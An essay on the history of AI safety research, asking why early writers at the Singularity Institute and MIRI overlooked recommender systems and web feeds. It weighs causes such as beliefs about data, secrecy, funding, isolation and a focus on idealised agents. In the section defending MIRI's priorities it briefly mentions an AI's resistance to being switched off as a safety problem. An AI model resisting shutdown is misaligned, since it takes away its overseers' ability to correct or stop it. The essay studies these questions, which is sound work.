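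Enormous stakes are a good reason not to spend time on privacy or biased adverts for their own sake, but researchers might still learn something about dangerous systems by studying a working one. To dismiss web systems altogether, the writers also had to believe that they could learn little from these systems.

### The belief that data was a dead end

Many of the people thinking about AGI in the 2000s believed that existing methods would not produce it. Goertzel visited Google in 2007 and decided that its methods would not lead to AGI. Yudkowsky thought in 2008 that neural networks had failed for 30 years to produce real AI.

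That view was reasonable given the systems they could see. Microsoft's click predictor added up weighted features that people had chosen by hand. Krueger changed his mind about machine learning in late 2012, when he watched an online course by Geoffrey Hinton, whose team had just won the leading image-recognition contest. He learned from it that deep networks learn their own features and build complicated ones out of simple ones, an idea he would not have got from studying an advert ranker, however closely. He had thought real AI was probably a century away, but now thought it was more like a couple of decades.

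Many AI researchers shared the writers' outlook. According to Muehlhauser, few experts after about 1973 suggested that human-level AI might arrive in the medium term, partly because researchers remembered how badly the field's early predictions had failed. Even people whose job was to build AGI were slow to believe in simply making networks bigger. Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then OpenAI, recalls a 2019 talk at DeepMind in which Jan Leike, a safety researcher there, argued that AGI was about six years away. In *What just happened?*, part of a 2026 retrospective on the alignment field, Ngo writes that almost nobody else at the company except its co-founder Shane Legg seemed sympathetic.

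A few people had done better, including the roboticist Hans Moravec. In about 1998 he extrapolated the growth of computing power and expected machines suitable for humanlike robots in the 2020s. He also foresaw that AI researchers would have to wait until the necessary computers were cheap. But he was forecasting hardware, so a reader he convinced in 2007 might have worried about the 2020s but would have had no reason to study Amazon's table of similar products.

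By late 2026, models that first learned by predicting text from the web could carry out long software and research tasks. The writers were therefore badly wrong about data in general, though they were right that click prediction would not become a general intelligence. Google's translation system was the product that should have interested them most, because it learned from web text and kept improving as the amount of text increased. Its successors kept the task of predicting words but replaced nearly everything else, including the table of word counts.

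If this belief explains the neglect, attention should have shifted once deep learning proved the belief wrong. Alignment researchers did begin turning to ordinary machine learning in 2016, and by the early 2020s most of the field worked on it, but only a few of them turned to feeds. The belief is therefore a much better explanation for why the early writers ignored the web companies' methods than for why they ignored the effects on users.

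Krueger's memoir supports this distinction. As a student he thought machine learning was a hopeless route to real AI, and he worried about it for that reason. He imagined cheap, stupid algorithms deciding who got a job or a place at a good school, which products people could buy, and whether anybody would listen to their ideas. Goertzel had the same low opinion of statistical software, but it led him to ignore the software's effects. Krueger also worried that competition would eventually drive people to replace themselves with real AI, and Hinton's course made that danger seem much closer.

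### Whether anyone called it AI

Bostrom told CNN in 2006 that a lot of advanced AI had entered everyday products, and that people stop calling something AI once it becomes useful and common enough. Researchers call this the AI effect. One simple explanation, then, is that the safety writers overlooked search engines and recommender systems because they no longer saw them as AI.

Bostrom's remark is evidence against this, since he was pointing out that such products did contain AI. Eight years later he counted Google's search engine as AI in *Superintelligence*. The Institute also invited Google's director of research to speak about AI at its conference. Bostrom and the Institute knew what Google did and still considered it irrelevant.

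The systems' not being labeled AI was probably not the main reason for the neglect, because people who did call them AI also paid little attention to their effects. In 2008 the AAAI convened a panel of leading AI researchers, whose report hardly mentioned the web. Engineers at machine-learning conferences rarely discussed harm either.

A weaker version of the explanation is more plausible. The Singularity Summits covered self-driving cars and IBM's quiz-playing computer, so a useful product could still attract attention if it visibly did something clever. A well-placed advert does not look like the work of a mind. Throughout his memoir, Krueger also distinguishes "Real AI", the kind he knew from science fiction, from everything else.

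### Secrecy

Google kept its ranking formula secret, and Microsoft's engineers did not describe Bing's feedback loops publicly until 2012. Outsiders in 2007 could have learned little about how a year of search results or adverts changed the people who saw them.

If secrecy had stopped the safety writers from studying web systems, they would probably have complained about it, as the philosopher Lawrence Hinman did in 2005. They would at least have used what was public. Narayanan and Shmatikov needed only the public Netflix ratings for their research, and Sweeney needed only ordinary web searches.

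Around 2010, one of the Institute's research associates was working at Google. The associate later said they had joined the Institute hoping to work on the mathematics of decision theory. They found less of it than expected and left the programme later that year. An employee could not have published Google's secrets, but the example suggests that access alone did not make web systems attractive to the kind of person the Institute recruited.

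Access is a much bigger obstacle to studying the most advanced AI today than it was to studying recommendation systems in the 2000s, when a person with a laptop could reproduce a fair version of the Netflix recommender. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips, and many researchers feel they must join a company to work on the best systems. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that staff avoided some projects because they doubted the company would let them publish the results.

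### Money and people

In 2011 the Singularity Institute was still spending only about $500,000 a year, about as much as Google took in every few minutes. For a few months in 2009, Grace stayed with people who were worried about AI, and counted about twenty of them in the South Bay, though many more commented on the relevant blogs.

Lack of money easily explains why such a small group never produced a large study of feeds, but it doesn't explain why the staff chose the projects they did. The 2011 work list included a panel on diet. In 2013 Grace spent a semester at MIRI measuring how quickly algorithms had improved in various areas of computer science. The next year she studied the 1975 conference on genetic engineering at Asilomar and the physicist Leó Szilárd, to find out whether people had ever dealt usefully with a risk years in advance. If the organisation could afford the Szilárd study,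 it could also have afforded a short paper on Amazon or a simulated feed with five users.

If a shortage of money had been the main obstacle, some of the new funding in 2017 should have produced a body of work on recommender systems. By Ngo's count, Open Philanthropy, the foundation where Karnofsky led grant-making on AI, gave $30 million to OpenAI, almost $10 million to university groups and $3.75 million to MIRI that year. Together, these grants were nearly 90 times what the Institute had spent in a year at the start of the decade. Yet Vendrov and Nixon guessed that in 2019 hardly anybody was working full-time on aligning recommender systems.

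### Slow and scattered harm

The sociologists Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk proposed a general theory of why some problems get attention in *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems* (1988). In their model, problems compete for space in "public arenas", such as newspapers, courts, parliaments and charitable foundations. Each arena has room for only a few at a time, because journalists have a fixed number of pages and legislators a fixed number of hours. A problem's seriousness matters less than one might expect. It also helps if the problem is dramatic, new and related to what people in the arena already care about.

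The theory fits some of the examples that safety writers chose. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* used the flash crash, which was over in minutes, as its warning about deployed software, and a speaker at the 2007 Summit used a computer worm. A machine that turns the Earth into paperclips is also easier to remember than a feed that slightly changes what millions of people read, on no particular date and with no obvious victims.

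The theory is also less able to explain why safety writers chose a risk that had never harmed anybody, that most experts thought absurd, and that drew very little attention in any ordinary public arena. People in the writers' own small arena had unusual preferences, which the theory takes as given rather than explains.

Slowness also explains why safety writers overlooked some of the harms, but not all of them. Even in the 2020s, researchers running experiments with thousands of people have struggled to detect effects on political hostility, so a writer in 2007 could hardly have noticed them. The exposure of Netflix subscribers, however, was sudden and easy to demonstrate, and it had obvious victims. Safety writers did not take it up either, presumably because it did not threaten humanity's survival.

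### Tools and company

People tend to choose problems that suit their tools. Ngo makes this complaint about academic machine learning, saying that reinforcement learning theorists spent years on cases small enough to write out as a table because they could prove things about them.

The same pressure probably affected the safety writers. They had expected utility theory, which works well for an imaginary agent with a clear goal but is little help in understanding a teenager looking at a phone. They did not invent this picture of AI. Burden and colleagues note that AI research as a whole was moving towards models of rational agents that maximise expected value. The textbook by Russell and Norvig, Google's director of research, was organised around such agents, so its students would have learned the same picture.

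The writers also had little contact with people who used other tools. In 2013, Krueger joined one of the world's best deep learning groups, at the University of Montreal. When a labmate asked him what would happen after superhuman AI, he answered that it would "eat the earth", and the others looked at him as if he were crazy. He found that most of them had not thought about the subject. After *Superintelligence* came out, the group argued about it on their mailing list for 66 replies, 21 of them from Krueger and 11 from his supervisor, Yoshua Bengio. Bengio, who later became a prominent campaigner on AI risk, thought at the time that people were reading too much science fiction.

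Transformer describes how researchers worried about extinction built their own system of training, funding and publishing. According to Krueger, most academics regarded them as very fringe until recently. Some safety researchers told him they did not publish at machine-learning conferences because everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them.

Contact with engineers made it easier for safety researchers to think about feeds but did not ensure that they would, so isolation explains at most part of the neglect. Among people who moved between the two fields, Krueger connected them with his simulated news site. But *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Amodei co-wrote while working at Google, gave web systems a few sentences and judged most recommendations fairly harmless.

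### A safety group for the systems of 2010

In 2020 a LessWrong reader was struck by how much safety work seemed to concern hypothetical AI instead of the kind companies were building. Another reader imagined a tiny organisation that in about 2010 had tried to align scaled-up versions of that year's best AI.

The second reader expected that most of the group's work would have succeeded at first and then led nowhere, because deep learning replaced the methods it was about. Early results might still have attracted talent and money, which the group could have moved to deep learning once that began to win. The reader also listed ways in which the plan could have gone wrong:

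- The group might have become a laughing stock by 2015, when its chosen methods looked obsolete, and taken the whole field down with it.
- It might have been too committed to change direction, while leaving no room for anyone else to work on deep learning.
- It might have stated its problems less clearly than MIRI did, and so attracted people who answered the wrong questions.
- Success might have brought a takeover. The reader thought this had happened to Drexler, whom academics and industry pushed out of nanotechnology once there was government money to spend on ordinary materials science under that name.

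The last danger is not fanciful. The word "alignment" now covers a lot of work that makes commercial chatbots more useful.

Another reader replied that the group could have created data sets and public rankings, which tend to stay useful after the methods change. Nearly every plan for alignment involves predicting what people prefer, but this reader knew of only two suitable data sets. Predicting what people prefer was the main business of the web companies, and the Netflix ratings had been available since 2006. A group that started from the most widely used systems of 2010 would have had many recorded preferences and good examples of how such records mislead.

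Another participant in the discussion defended researchers who kept working on hypothetical designs. A researcher who switches and has to retrain might work at only 60 per cent of their former productivity for a long time. If each kind of work is useful only when AGI arrives by the matching route, switching makes sense once the chance of the new route exceeds 62.5 per cent, since 0.625 × 0.6 equals 0.375 × 1. In 2007 hardly anyone would have put the chance that AGI would come from systems that learn from web data that high.

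That rule is right for one person with fixed skills, but a group can split its work. The first person to study a neglected subject usually learns more than the fifth person to study a familiar one. Christiano's 2016 case for working on ordinary machine learning required only a modest chance that ordinary machine learning would lead to AGI.

### The case for their priorities

The safety writers' choice can look right even without Bostrom's billion years. Vendrov and Nixon hoped that better recommendations would add a million years of healthy life annually, or 20 million over 20 years. If seven billion people have an average of 40 years left to live, their extinction would take away 280 billion years of life. A project that lowered the risk of extinction by one chance in 14,000 would therefore do as much good as 20 years of better recommendations, even counting only people alive today.

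Few people outside the Institute were trying to lower the risk from advanced AI. Muehlhauser found a 1972 survey that asked 67 computer scientists when machines would match adult human intelligence. About 27 per cent of them expected it within 20 years. He knew of no further survey until 2005. Web systems, by contrast, had critics in several academic fields and engineers with large budgets. Nobody has a way to measure whether the four people at the Institute lowered the risk by one in 14,000.

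Defenders also deny that the imaginary agents were predictions. According to *What just happened?*, Nate Soares of MIRI explained in 2015 that MIRI's research was guided by the question of what people would still be unable to solve "even if the challenge were far simpler". If nobody can make an agent with a clear goal and readable code safe, a huge network that nobody understands will be harder still. This is a good reply to the charge that MIRI studied the wrong kind of machine, but it only covers problems that the simpler agent already has, such as resistance to being switched off. A feed changes the people whose clicks it learns from, and a theorist who leaves those people out to simplify the problem also leaves out this effect, which is the part that matters.

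Ngo adds that work on real products can backfire. Safety researchers at OpenAI helped develop the technique of training language models on people's ratings. Raters preferred a model trained this way to a version of GPT-3 more than 100 times its size. Some of these researchers also worked on WebGPT, which looked things up online, because they hoped it would make models more honest. WebGPT became the direct forerunner of ChatGPT, whose launch Ngo regards as one of the events that most accelerated AI. Christiano, who worked on the ratings technique, has argued that ChatGPT would have had much the same effect without it. If Ngo is right, a safety group that studied YouTube in 2010 might mostly have helped YouTube keep people watching.

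Ngo now works on theories of agency and admits that readers could see him as promoting his own field, although he was dismissive of it for his first five years in AI safety. His example also applies only partly here, because Sweeney studied Google's adverts from outside the company and gave it nothing it could use to sell more of them.

Commenters on Ngo's retrospective disagreed about how well the early writers had reasoned. Wei Dai, who had taken part in these discussions from the start, objected that MIRI had for years planned to build a self-improving Friendly AI with a small team that might include just one philosopher. Dai thought this showed its strategy was as poor as anyone's. Ngo answered that the plan at least failed gracefully, because its first step was to understand agency, and when that proved too hard, nobody had built anything dangerous.

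Another reader thought that theory has to come after machines, since steam engines preceded thermodynamics by more than a century. Somebody corrected this history, saying that James Watt's engine depended on research into heat by Joseph Black, a friend who lent Watt money. In this account, the theorist and the engineer talked, and each had something the other needed.
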